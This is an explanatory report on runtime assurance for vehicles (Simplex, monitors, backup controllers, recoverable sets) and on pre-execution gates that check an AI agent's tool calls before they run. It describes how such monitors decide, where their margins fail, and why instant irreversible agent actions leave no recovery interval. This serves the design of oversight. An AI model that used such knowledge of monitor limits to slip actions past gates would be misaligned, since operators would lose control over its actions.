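# Recovering after a mistake or checking before the act: runtime assurance in vehicles and irreversible actions of AI agents

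## What are runtime assurance and pre-execution gating?

Runtime assurance is a method for running a machine under a controller that nobody has proved safe. A trusted monitor watches the controller while the machine runs, and a simpler, verified backup (one that engineers have shown to meet its requirements) takes over before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from. The method grew out of control engineering and has been used in fighter aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots.

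Pre-execution gating is a related safeguard for AI systems that act through software, for instance by sending messages or running code. When the system requests an action, the action goes ahead only if it first passes a check.

Runtime assurance and pre-execution gating both address the problem that a system's most capable component is often the one whose behaviour is hardest to guarantee. They differ in when they intervene. Runtime assurance can act after a mistake has begun, because a car that starts to go wrong is usually still some distance from what it would hit. Pre-execution gating checks an action before it happens, because an email sent to the wrong person arrives before anyone can correct the mistake.

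### One car and its backup

For example, when a car approaches a stationary obstacle, its *primary controller* does the driving. This controller is capable and may be a learned policy (a neural network that learned to drive from data or by trial and error), but no one has proved that it will always slow down in time. The *backup controller* can only brake until the car stops. The *monitor* measures position and speed many times a second and calculates whether braking could still stop the car short of the obstacle. The primary controller drives while there is a comfortable margin for stopping. When that margin is nearly gone, the monitor disconnects the primary controller and the backup controller applies the brakes.

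In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues proved a version of this example safe with a theorem prover, a program that checks the steps of a mathematical proof. They treat the primary controller as a black box, assuming only that its acceleration never exceeds a fixed limit. They assume much more about the brakes and the monitor. For example, the monitor takes readings at intervals, so the switch must come early enough to allow for the distance the car travels between readings. More generally, they require the monitor to detect the problem while the backup still has time to correct it.

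The primary controller can be a person. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, where the pilot is the primary controller and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and then pulls up.

When a runtime assurance system brakes a vehicle, the primary controller has usually already made a mistake, such as holding its speed for a second when it should have slowed. The design depends on intervening between that mistake and the harm it could cause.

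Engineers describe the interval with sets of states, where a state of the car is a position together with a speed. The *safe set* contains every state that the specification allows, so a car that has not touched the obstacle is in it. The *recoverable set* is smaller. It contains the states from which the backup controller can reach a lasting safe condition without leaving the safe set on the way. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is still in the safe set, but no brake can save it, and it is outside the recoverable set. The *recoverability margin* is the time or distance left before the system leaves the recoverable set. A monitor that waited for the car to leave the safe set would be waiting for the crash. (Terminology varies: Hobbs and colleagues call the full set of allowed states the "constraint set"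 and keep "safe set" for states from which the system can stay out of trouble.)

The recoverable set is always defined for a particular backup. Stronger brakes enlarge it, and a wet road shrinks it. The lasting safe condition also depends on the vehicle. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup may have to bring it into a circle it can keep flying. A spacecraft may need a safe orbit.

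Monitors and gates can both make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful action that a check lets through, and a *false alarm* is a harmless one that it stops. For the car, a miss means a collision that the monitor failed to predict, and a false alarm means an emergency stop on an empty road. Which error is worse depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that an elevator door should almost never miss a person in its way, even if it sometimes reopens needlessly. In a fighter aircraft, false alarms have to be very rare because an unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the mission.

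### Simplex, and its appeal for learned components

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had developed by the mid-1990s. It was motivated by the risk of changing industrial software, not by learned controllers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories whose managers were afraid to modify their own software. In one anecdote, a research department finds a way to improve yield and quality, but the line manager blocks it because the technician who wrote the control programs has left and the last attempt to modify the code shut down the whole process.

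Simplex was an answer to that manager because it let a plant try new software online, with a trusted safety controller ready to take over if the new module malfunctioned. Sha and colleagues built a demonstration around an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps balancing it, and invited audience members to insert arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. They report that control performance could improve but not degrade.

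Sha restated the idea more generally in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, whose committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. A sophisticated controller written for the 777 normally flies the aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

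Runtime assurance is attractive for learned components because the safety proof doesn't depend on them. In the standard design, described by Phan, Yang and colleagues in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers certify the monitor and the backup in advance, and the machine stays under proper control even if the primary controller has bugs. Verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it after an update. This matters a great deal for neural networks, which developers retrain often and can rarely prove correct. Commercial aviation requires designers to show that certain failures are less likely than one in a billion flight hours, and it is hard to see how testing could show that for a large network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still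 treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach, and turns to Simplex to cover the gaps left by testing and verification.

The claim that only the monitor and backup need verifying requires two small qualifications. Some designs work with an unverified backup because the monitor checks each escape route the backup proposes and the system keeps the last good route in reserve. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance adds to confidence in a system but does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

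### An agent, a tool call and a gate

An *agent* is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts through software tools. A *tool call* is one request from an agent to a program or service, such as "send this email", along with the address and text.

Suppose a software company uses an agent for customer support. A customer writes that the company has charged her twice and that its program crashes when she opens it. In the course of an afternoon the agent does five things:

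- It edits a file, the troubleshooting notes that the support staff share.
- It changes a row in the customer database to correct her subscription.
- It issues a refund for the second charge.
- It emails her to explain.
- It publishes a software package, meant to fix the crash, on a public site where anyone can download it.

Each of these calls can go wrong even when all the tools work correctly. The agent might overwrite a colleague's notes, alter the row of another customer with the same surname, or refund ten times the right amount. The email could contain somebody else's details, and the package could contain a password. The agent has permission for all of these calls, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not determine whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

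A *pre-execution gate* is a check that must approve an action before it takes effect. *Soteria* (2026), a system for language-model agents, puts one before every tool call. The gate first tests whether the inputs satisfy the tool's stated preconditions. It then checks whether adding the proposed call to the record of the agent's earlier calls would violate any written policy. If it would, the call never runs. With a policy of one refund per charge, such a gate would stop the support agent from refunding the same charge twice, because the first refund would already be in the record. It would not catch a wrong email address unless a policy covered addresses. *Soteria* also checks the tool's result after an approved call and aborts the rest of the run if that check fails, but by then the call has already taken effect.

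Gates can be much simpler than this. The default gate that Waghmare and Sufi evaluate asks for approval of any call classified above the levels for reading and for exact restoration. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) summarizes the principle as "validators before actuators", meaning that the system checks the plan and the arguments before any action can affect the world.

The *commit point* is the moment after which the operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, can no longer undo an action's effect. Database engineers use "commit" more narrowly, for the moment a database makes a change permanent. The two moments can differ. For example, the support agent may commit a change to the wrong row in the database sense while the company can still write the old value back.

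That repair needs a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a state that someone can restore later. A snapshot works for the file too, but Waghmare and Sufi note that putting the old version back can erase a colleague's later work. For money, the usual remedy is *compensation*, a later action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. The refund in the example is itself compensation for the mistaken charge, and if the agent gets it wrong, the company will need another compensating step, perhaps with the customer's cooperation. Compensation also comes late, so a wrong charge can leave a customer short of money for a week before anyone returns it.

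An *irreversible action* is one after which the operator can neither restore the earlier state nor compensate for the change. The email with another customer's details is a likely example, since deleting the stored message does not make its reader forget it. The package with the password in it is another likely example once a stranger has a copy. Deciding which actions are irreversible, and under what conditions, is harder than these examples suggest.

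### What can take the place of the interval?

The car's monitor can act after a mistake has begun, and it doesn't need to know whether each command is correct. Sha's 2008 paper explains this through a comparison with a fast but unproven sorting program. A simple verified routine can check whether the program's output is in order before anyone uses it, and if it isn't, a slow but trusted program sorts the list instead. With a vehicle, there may be no way to tell whether a given command is correct, but Sha argues that it is still safe to execute the command if the resulting state stays within the margin that the simple controller can handle.

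A vehicle's monitor may also check a command before it reaches the wheels, but it only has to establish that the brakes will still work afterwards, not whether accelerating is a good idea. When the support agent proposes to email a customer's details to an address, a backup may be unable to retrieve them once they are sent, so somebody or something has to decide beforehand whether the email should go.

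Several recent papers on agents note this difference but do not resolve it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), on agents that propose changes to cloud infrastructure, contrasts runtime shields for continuous controllers with a gate that stops a discrete change before it executes, and acknowledges that the gate's judgement of what a change means remains probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models' advice in industrial plants, adopts the separation between an untrusted component and an independent check but disclaims the formal guarantees of Simplex. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such methods transfer to language-model agents, because these agents' failures come from faulty reasoning and disregarded protocols, while classical dependability work dealt with broken hardware and explicit logic errors.

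Work by Sha and colleagues from 1995 suggests that software can have a margin of its own. For systems that move in discrete steps, they defined the margin as the smallest number of hazardous states a system must pass through between normal operation and damage. Their everyday example is the child-proof cap on a medicine bottle, which someone has to push down before it will open. By this count, an email tool that sends immediately has no margin, while one that first saves a draft for someone to release has a margin of one step.

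Vehicles and agents therefore differ in degree, since operators can undo or hold back many digital actions, and some physical ones, such as a drone releasing its cargo, cannot be undone. Each action has to be tested to establish how large the difference is and whether it calls for a different kind of safeguard.

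## How does a vehicle know that it still has time to recover?

A vehicle's monitor has to predict whether there is still time to recover, because no instrument on board measures the time left. It predicts what the backup controller would do if it took over now or a moment from now, and whether that would keep the vehicle inside the safe set. The prediction has to be fast because the vehicle keeps moving during the calculation, and any errors should tend to make the monitor switch too early rather than too late.

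### What counts as recoverable

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, build the recoverable set R from four ingredients. C is the safe set. The backup controller is fixed in advance. T is a length of time, the horizon. S₀ is a smaller region inside C that the system never leaves once the backup is running there. If φ(t, x) stands for the state that the system reaches after the backup has run for t seconds from state x, then

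R = { x ∈ C : φ(t, x) ∈ C for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) ∈ S₀ }

S₀ plays the part of the lasting safe condition, and the backup has T seconds to reach it without leaving C.

For a car approaching an obstacle, a state consists of the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and C contains every state in which that distance is greater than zero. S₀ contains the states in which the car has stopped before reaching the obstacle, since a stationary car with its brakes on stays where it is. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, the car needs 4 seconds to stop, so the prediction horizon T must be at least 4 seconds. If T were 3 seconds, the prediction would end with the car still moving at 5 m/s, and the state would fail the test even if the obstacle were a kilometre away.

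No computer can simulate the backup forever, but a short prediction is enough for a lasting guarantee if the predicted path enters S₀, a region that the backup never leaves. Hobbs and colleagues describe such regions as seeds. Engineers can usually find a small one from what they know about the machine, and the backup's trajectories then extend it to a much larger recoverable set. One of their examples is a spacecraft that must keep a minimum distance from another craft nearby. With its engine off, it can drift around the other craft on an ellipse that never comes nearer than that distance, and these ellipses make up S₀.

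A monitor can test whether a state is in R in two ways. The first is to check the state against a formula for the boundary of R, which engineers can sometimes work out beforehand. For a car heading straight at a wall, the condition is v² ≤ 2bd, where v is the speed, b the braking deceleration and d the distance to the wall. For many machines, there is no such formula, or only one so cautious that it excludes much of R. The monitor can then simulate the backup from the current state and check that the path stays in the safe set. Simulation needs more computing on board but works better when the surroundings change. It checks only the points it computes, so the path could in principle leave the safe set between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider this acceptable for most practical purposes, and suggest finer time steps or a slightly smaller safe set where it isn't.

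Because R is defined for one particular backup, it can exclude states that a better manoeuvre would save. The set of all states that some permissible control could keep safe is called the *viability kernel*. If the car can only brake, a backup that brakes at full force can recover from every state in the kernel. A backup that braked at only 3 m/s² would need 67 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the monitor would have to intervene while full braking could still stop the car with 27 m to spare.

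### Where the braking has to start

At 20 m/s, the car leaves the recoverable set when the gap falls below 40 m. A monitor that intervened only at the edge of the safe set, where the gap is zero, would intervene 40 m too late.

Checking only one step ahead hardly helps a vehicle recover in time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state is unsafe, it may be too late to correct. A monitor that checked every 0.1 seconds whether the next state would be a collision would let a car drive on until it was 2 m from an obstacle. If the brakes then took 0.2 seconds to engage, the car would hit the obstacle at full speed.

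A monitor that switched at exactly 40 m would also be too late. Once it lets the primary controller carry on, it cannot switch for another 0.1 seconds, and the brakes then need 0.2 seconds to take effect. The car covers 6 m in those 0.3 seconds at 20 m/s, which raises the threshold to 46 m.

The primary controller may also do something worse than hold its speed. Suppose it can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The monitor knows nothing else about it, so it has to assume that this is what will happen. If δ is the total delay and a is the greatest acceleration, the gap that the car needs is

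d = vδ + ½aδ² + (v + aδ)² / 2b

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before the brakes engage, here 6.1 m. By then the car is doing 20.9 m/s, and the last term gives a stopping distance of 43.7 m. The threshold is therefore about 49.8 m. Nearly all of the extra 3.8 m comes from braking from a slightly higher speed, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

Now suppose the gap is 100 m and the car holds 20 m/s. The car is about 50 m from the threshold, which gives a recoverability margin of about 2.5 seconds, or 25 checks. In that time the primary controller can make mistakes and correct them without intervention. The monitor has to recalculate at every check because the threshold rises with speed, and at 25 m/s it would be 74.7 m.

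### How often to check

The designer chooses the interval between checks, which affects how early the monitor has to act. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) works through this choice for a robot programming framework and demonstrates the framework on a surveillance drone. Part of the motivation was a widely used autopilot whose low-level controller flew well for most of a mission but overshot at high speed and hit obstacles. Such a controller is worth keeping if something else can handle the few dangerous moments.

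In SOTER, the monitor runs every Δ seconds. It calculates all the states that the robot could reach in the next 2Δ seconds under any commands, and if any of them lies outside the safe set, it switches to the backup. The calculation covers two intervals because the next check is one interval away, and the backup, which runs on its own cycle, may need up to one more interval to issue its first command. In the sample code for the drone, the monitor runs every 150 milliseconds, so the calculation covers the next 300 milliseconds.

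Desai and colleagues prove that a robot built this way never leaves the safe set, but their definition of that set is stricter than the one used so far. The backup must be able to take over in any state in the set and keep the robot inside it indefinitely. Their safe set is therefore a recoverable set in this report's terms, and "the gap is more than zero" would not be enough to define it.

A longer interval between checks makes the system more cautious. If the car's monitor checked once a second instead of ten times, the threshold at 20 m/s would rise from 49.8 m to 81.9 m. A car starting with a gap of 100 m would cross that threshold before the next check.

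A very short interval can instead make the robot switch back and forth between its controllers. SOTER returns control to the primary controller once the robot is back in a smaller, "safer" region, from which no command could take it out of the safe set within two intervals. If the interval is short and the safer region is large, the boundaries for handing control over and handing it back lie close together, and the robot may cross them repeatedly. Desai and colleagues leave the choice of interval and region to the programmer and list automatic tuning as future work.

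### Three ways to decide when to intervene

SOTER considers every command that the primary controller could give. The three methods that Kim and colleagues compare start from what the primary controller is about to do and use a known backup to judge whether it is acceptable.

*Backup control barrier functions* adjust the primary controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. At each step, the computer simulates the backup from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin along its path. For the car, the margin is the distance left after a full stop, which is 60 m when the gap is 100 m. The computer then looks for the command closest to the requested one that keeps the margin from shrinking faster than a permitted rate, which falls to zero as the margin does.

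A simplified version for the car, ignoring delays, might let the leftover distance shrink each second by no more than its current size. At 20 m/s and a gap of 60 m, the leftover distance is 20 m, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² when the gap is 50 m and at the full 5 m/s² when the gap is 40 m. The car slows progressively, and the computer uses the backup only to calculate these limits, never to drive.

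*Model predictive shielding* makes a yes-or-no decision at each check:

1. The monitor simulates the primary controller for one check interval, followed by the backup.
2. If the whole path stays in the safe set and ends in S₀, the primary controller drives for that interval.
3. If the path fails, the backup takes over.

The 49.8 m threshold came from a test of this form, but that test assumed the primary controller would give the worst command it could. If the monitor can predict that the controller will hold the car's speed, the car passes the test down to 46 m.

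The *gatekeeper algorithm* runs the same simulation with many handover times. It starts with the longest, for example ten seconds of the primary controller followed by the backup, and tries shorter times until one passes. That is the longest time for which the primary controller can keep going with a tested escape at the end. The primary controller may then drive for that long, and the monitor can search again before the time is up. If no handover time passes, the backup takes over.

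Model predictive shielding and the gatekeeper algorithm both test a plan before committing to it. The plan runs the primary controller for a while, then hands over to the backup controller. Shielding tries a single handover time, while the gatekeeper algorithm tries a range of them.

A later handover to the backup can pass the safety check even when an earlier one fails. For example, suppose a car has to cross a railway line and its backup is to stop. Model predictive shielding would never let it start crossing, because an immediate stop partway across would leave it on the tracks. The gatekeeper algorithm would find that driving for four seconds and then stopping puts the car safely on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that whenever model predictive shielding lets the primary controller act, the gatekeeper algorithm does too. They prove the same for backup control barrier functions,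 except for states on the boundary of the region where that method does not intervene.

They also ran the three methods in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot had to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through it repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to hide in a pocket at the side. In the second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle moving in the next lane, and the backup was to change to an empty lane beyond that vehicle.

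| Method | Hallway: primary controller left alone | Hallway: reached the goal | Motorway: primary controller left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier functions | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper algorithm | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the robots using the other two methods kept retreating to the pocket and never finished. The robot using the gatekeeper algorithm hid once, waited for the obstacle to pass, and then continued. On the motorway, the other two methods made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear. In the hallway, the gatekeeper search took about 11 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 1.3 for shielding, but the difference disappeared when the computer tested all the handover times in parallel.

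These are averages over five trials per task, all in simulation. One of the authors, Dimitra Panagou, also helped develop the gatekeeper algorithm. The ordering is still credible because part of it follows from the proofs. The size of the advantage will depend on the task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that with a short search range or a coarse set of handover times, the gatekeeper algorithm behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

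The gatekeeper algorithm's extra freedom depends on a stronger assumption, that the primary controller will do what the simulation predicted for the full four seconds. Halfway across the railway line, the car is outside the recoverable set, so if the primary controller is a neural network that brakes for a shadow on the tracks, the backup cannot get the car to safety. Model predictive shielding depends on the prediction for only one check interval, and SOTER's worst-case calculation does not depend on it at all. For a controller that nobody has verified, this seems a substantial reason to accept some unnecessary interventions.

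### Keeping an escape route in storage

All of these methods need a backup that engineers trust. Mehmood and colleagues remove that requirement in a design they call Black-Box Simplex, where both controllers may be unverified and even wrong. The monitor always holds one complete escape plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
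2. The backup controller tries to build a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere the system can stay safely for good, such as parked at the side of the road.
3. The monitor simulates the plan, allowing for disturbances if there are any.
4. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, the stored plan stays.
5. The system executes the first command of whichever plan is now in storage.

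The system is provably safe, however bad either controller's proposals are. It starts with a safe stored plan, the monitor replaces the stored plan only with another safe one, and every command that reaches the machine comes from it.

This design also handles slow computation. If the monitor cannot finish a check in time, it abandons the check and the machine follows the stored plan. The usual result is an unnecessary retreat, whereas a late check in the other designs reduces the recoverability margin.

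A monitor that rejected every proposal would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove when the primary controller keeps full control. Its commands must always leave a safe plan available, the backup must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. In one case study, fifteen modelled F-16s had to cross a circle under the control of neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew alone, but with Black-Box Simplex all fifteen crossed and kept 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like traffic on a roundabout.

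The difficulty shifts to the monitor, which must simulate plans accurately and quickly enough to approve new ones. It also needs a safe plan at the start.

### A tube around the recovery path

Simulating the backup shows whether an escape exists, but usually not how much margin it leaves. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026; preprint submitted to the IEEE) replaces the simulation with a distance. The method draws a tube around a reference path that the backup would follow. If the vehicle's state is inside the tube, the backup can bring it back to the path.

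The guarantee relies on *contraction*, a property of some controllers under which any two nearby trajectories draw closer together over time. The distance to the reference path combines errors in position, speed and other quantities into one number, L. If the backup takes over at time τ while the state is inside a tube of radius r, then at every later time t

L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) L(τ)

Here γ is the rate of contraction, which is 0.14 per second in the paper's quadrotor experiment, so the bound on the error halves about every five seconds. Engineers have to verify beforehand that the backup contracts at this rate throughout the tube, that the whole tube lies inside the safe set, and that the backup never needs more force than the motors can supply.

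The guarantee also holds under some disturbance. At the edge of the tube, the backup pulls the state inwards at a rate of at least γr. If wind and model errors together push outwards at no more than γr, the vehicle stays in the tube. It may not return fully to the path, but the remaining error eventually falls to at most the strength of the disturbance divided by γ.

The monitor decides when to switch by predicting the vehicle's path under the primary controller and finding the first moment at which that path would leave the tube. Any switch up to that moment is safe, so the monitor can switch earlier to make the handover smoother. A poorly chosen switching time reduces performance but not safety. At every check, the monitor also compares the measured state with the tube, allowing for how far the state could move before the next check, so the guarantee does not depend on a correct long-range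 prediction of the primary controller.

A tube is usually smaller than the true set of states from which recovery is possible. Berrueta and colleagues tested a two-dimensional example in which they could calculate this set, the viability kernel, exactly. They enlarged their tube step by step until it covered 82.9% of the kernel's area. Recovery is also possible from the states in the remaining 17%, but this backup does not guarantee it.

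They then tested the tube method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size as fast as possible. The obstacle's half-widths were between 0.66 and 0.80 m. The primary controller optimistically planned for a ball of radius 0.30 m, while the backup planned for the maximum half-width of 0.80 m. In twenty trials with different obstacles, starting positions and gusts, the tube method and backup control barrier functions both reached the goal every time. The tube method took 5.2 seconds on average, 22.5% less than the 6.7 seconds with backup control barrier functions, and its path was 7.9% shorter. It also passed closer to the obstacle, with a minimum clearance of about 15 cm against 23 cm.

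With a standard control barrier function, which has no backup, the vehicle collided in all twenty trials. That result shows very little, because the experimenters had set the function to avoid only the optimistic 0.30 m ball. The comparison with backup control barrier functions is fairer, since both methods used the same two controllers and the same information about the obstacle.

In seven of the trials, the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and it still recovered by switching there. It is encouraging that the quadrotor stayed in its tube even when gusts exceeded the theorem's limit, but recovery was not guaranteed during those gusts.

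The last test used a full-size autonomous racing car, driven at up to 20 m/s in the rain on the Putnam Park road course. The primary controller followed an aggressive line that relied on more grip than the wet track offered, and the backup followed a conservative one. About every tenth of a second, each planner published a prediction for the next five seconds. The monitor used these predictions to track the car's sideways distance from the conservative line and how fast that distance was changing. The tube allowed up to 1.41 m of sideways error if the error was not growing.

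The system carried out eight recoveries in thirty minutes of driving. In the one that the paper describes in detail, the monitor predicted that after 1.68 seconds a handover would no longer bring the car back inside the tube. It scheduled the handover for 0.75 seconds ahead, 0.93 seconds before that limit. Across the eight recoveries, the median of a combined error score (sideways error in metres plus its rate of change in metres per second) fell from 0.38 just before the handover to 0.04 after recovery.

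This is useful evidence that a monitor can do these calculations on board a real car, fast enough to act on them, although the on-board version replaced some of the exact calculations with approximations. The evidence that the recoveries prevented anything is weaker, because there were only eight events and no comparison run without the monitor. In the case described in detail, the sideways error peaked below half a metre, so the car was still inside its tube. The car also switched only away from the aggressive line, and Berrueta and colleagues leave for future work the question of when it could safely return.

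### What the margin rests on

The braking example assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², but on a wet road they might deliver 4. A monitor set for 5 m/s² would still switch at 49.8 m. If the car was holding 20 m/s, it would cover 4 m before the brakes engaged, leaving 45.8 m. It would need 50 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at nearly 6 m/s. With brakes that deliver 4 m/s², the monitor would have to switch at 60.7 m to be safe under the original worst-case assumptions. The proofs behind all of these methods apply to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees are invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model.

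One remedy is to include a range for the uncertain value in the model, such as braking between 4 and 6 m/s², and plan for the worst case. The guarantee then holds only while actual conditions stay within that range, so it can fail if the range is too narrow, as with the quadrotor in stronger gusts. But too wide a range shrinks the recoverable set so much that the primary controller is rarely in control.

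The monitor also needs accurate measurements of the vehicle's position and speed. If the car's speedometer reads 0.5 m/s too low at 20 m/s, the true threshold is about 2.3 m further out than the monitor calculates, and an error in the measured gap shifts the threshold by the same amount. Desai and colleagues assume trusted estimates of the drone's state that are accurate within known bounds. They also assume that every obstacle is stationary and on the map, and that there is no wind. These simplifications are reasonable for demonstrating a framework, but a drone over a real city would face wind, moving obstacles and obstacles missing from the map.

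Finally, the backup must be able to take control within the assumed delay, and whatever caused the primary controller's problem must not also have disabled the brakes or motors that the backup needs. Separation helps prevent such shared failures. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on dedicated hardware, so that a crash in one of them cannot bring down the operating system that the monitor needs.

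Runtime assurance also assumes that the state can change only by a limited amount between one check and the next, which is easy to overlook because it is so natural for vehicles. At 20 m/s, the gap to a stationary obstacle shrinks by 2 m every tenth of a second, and no command from the primary controller can close it instantly. By contrast, an AI agent can make a private file public with a single tool call.

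## What changes when an action takes effect at once?

Because a vehicle's state can change only so fast, there is a minimum time before it can come to harm. Let d be the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one, and let L be the highest speed at which the state can move. In t seconds the state moves at most Lt, so it is still at least d − Lt away from harm. Harm therefore takes at least

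d / L

seconds. For a car that can do at most 25 m/s and is 100 m from a stationary obstacle, that is 4 seconds. If the obstacle could also move, at up to 5 m/s, its speed would add to L and the minimum would fall to 3.3 seconds.

The monitor can use only part of that time to detect a mistake. With the brakes and delays assumed earlier, the car needs 70 m to stop from 25 m/s, which leaves 30 m, or 1.2 seconds. At ten checks a second, that allows about a dozen checks. The only fact about the primary controller needed to guarantee them is its top speed.

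A tool call changes the state differently. If x is the state before the call and a is the action, the state afterwards is

x⁺ = G(x, a)

where G describes what the action does. Nothing in this equation limits how far x⁺ can be from x. When an agent makes a private file public, the people who can read it go from five colleagues to everyone on the internet, and there is no moment at which only half the internet can read it. The computer may need a few milliseconds to process the call, but it passes through no intermediate state in which a monitor could catch the mistake. There is no top speed L, so d/L gives no minimum time.

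An operator can sometimes restore a limit by capping the size and rate of an agent's actions. If the support agent can refund at most $50 per call and make one such call a minute, it needs twenty calls and at least 19 minutes to lose $1,000. This works for refunds because the losses accumulate over many calls, but it doesn't protect a password, which the agent can reveal in one call.

### Flows and jumps

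Control theorists call a system *hybrid* if its state sometimes changes gradually (a *flow*) and sometimes all at once (a *jump*). Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*, give conditions under which such a system never leaves a chosen set K. They describe K with a *barrier function* B, which is zero or negative for states in K and positive for states outside it.

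A state can leave K in only two ways. It can flow across the boundary, or it can jump from a point inside to a point outside. With a single barrier function, the two main conditions are:

- **Flow:** ∇B(x) · v ≤ 0 for every state x just outside the boundary and every velocity v that the system can have there. In words, B never increases in that narrow strip, so the state cannot drift outwards through it.
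- **Jump:** B(y) ≤ 0 for every state y that a jump from x could produce, for every x in K from which the system can jump.

The flow condition applies only near the boundary of K, because a flowing state can't leave K without passing through there. Deep inside K, the state may move in any direction. The jump condition applies at every state in K from which a jump is possible, however far from the boundary. If even one jump from one of these states could land outside K, the system can leave K.

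Maghenem and Sanfelice use a thermostat as one example. The room's temperature changes continuously, while the heater jumps between on and off. To show that the temperature stays in its range, they check that the room cools when it is slightly above the range with the heater off, and warms when it is slightly below the range with the heater on. The jumps are easy to check because switching the heater does not immediately change the temperature.

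A jump can also change the quantity that has to stay within a safe limit. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, model a water tank whose pump must shut off once the level passes 9 units. This protective shutdown itself adds one more unit of water, which the model treats as instantaneous. If the tank could hold only 9.5 units, a monitor that waited for the level to get close to 9.5 would act too late, because the level would jump from 9 to 10 without passing through the values in between.

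For an agent, the jump condition becomes a test of each call. The gate should allow action a in state x only if every state that the action might produce is still in K, the recoverable set. A vehicle's monitor has little to do while the margin is large, but an agent's gate has to check calls even when everything has gone well so far, because the next one could be disastrous. The operator can save some of this work by checking a whole tool in advance. For example, if a tool can only add comments to an internal ticket, and no comment could do lasting damage, the gate doesn't need to examine each one.

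Maghenem and Sanfelice also require every jump to land in a state that the model describes. This requirement is easy to meet for a thermostat but hard to meet for an agent. Once an agent sends an email, for example, what happens next depends on the recipient, and the operator has no model of what the recipient will do.

### Predicting the whole effect

Vehicles and agents can both follow the rule of committing to an action only if the next state is recoverable. Yang and colleagues apply this rule to hybrid systems. At each check, the monitor reads the current state and the primary controller's current command, then calculates every state the system could reach before the next check. The primary controller stays in charge only if none of those states is unsafe and every state possible at the next check is recoverable. Otherwise the backup takes over.

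Finding the recoverable set is the hard part, because the backup may need any amount of time to bring the system to safety, and approximations tend to get looser the further ahead they extend. Yang and colleagues therefore find the set in advance, using barrier functions, and the onboard calculation covers only one interval between checks.

A vehicle monitor's prediction can also be crude. A car with a top speed of 25 m/s moves at most 2.5 m in a tenth of a second, whatever the primary controller does, so a monitor that ignored the command could add 2.5 m to its threshold and still be safe. No similar margin exists for a tool call. The same "share file" request might be harmless with one address and ruinous with another, and the only margin that covers both is to refuse every such request. The gate has to predict the whole effect of each particular call, and nobody can do that in advance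 if the call is new.

An action can leave the system in a recoverable state even if it can't be undone. If the support agent emails the right explanation to the right customer, the company can't take the email back, but it doesn't need to. The rule therefore permits irreversible actions like this one. But when nothing can correct the result, the next state is recoverable only if it is already acceptable, so the gate has to check whether the action itself is right, which a car's monitor doesn't have to do.

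How reliably a gate can screen actions depends on what it can observe. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) is a mathematical treatment of when an AI system may rely on a piece of information. It calls a guard *sound* if the guard accepts an action only when the action would be acceptable in every possible situation that matches what the guard observes. Suppose two customers are called Garcia and the gate observes only the surname on a proposed database change. The agent may have the right Garcia or the wrong one, and a sound gate has to refuse in both cases because it can't distinguish them.

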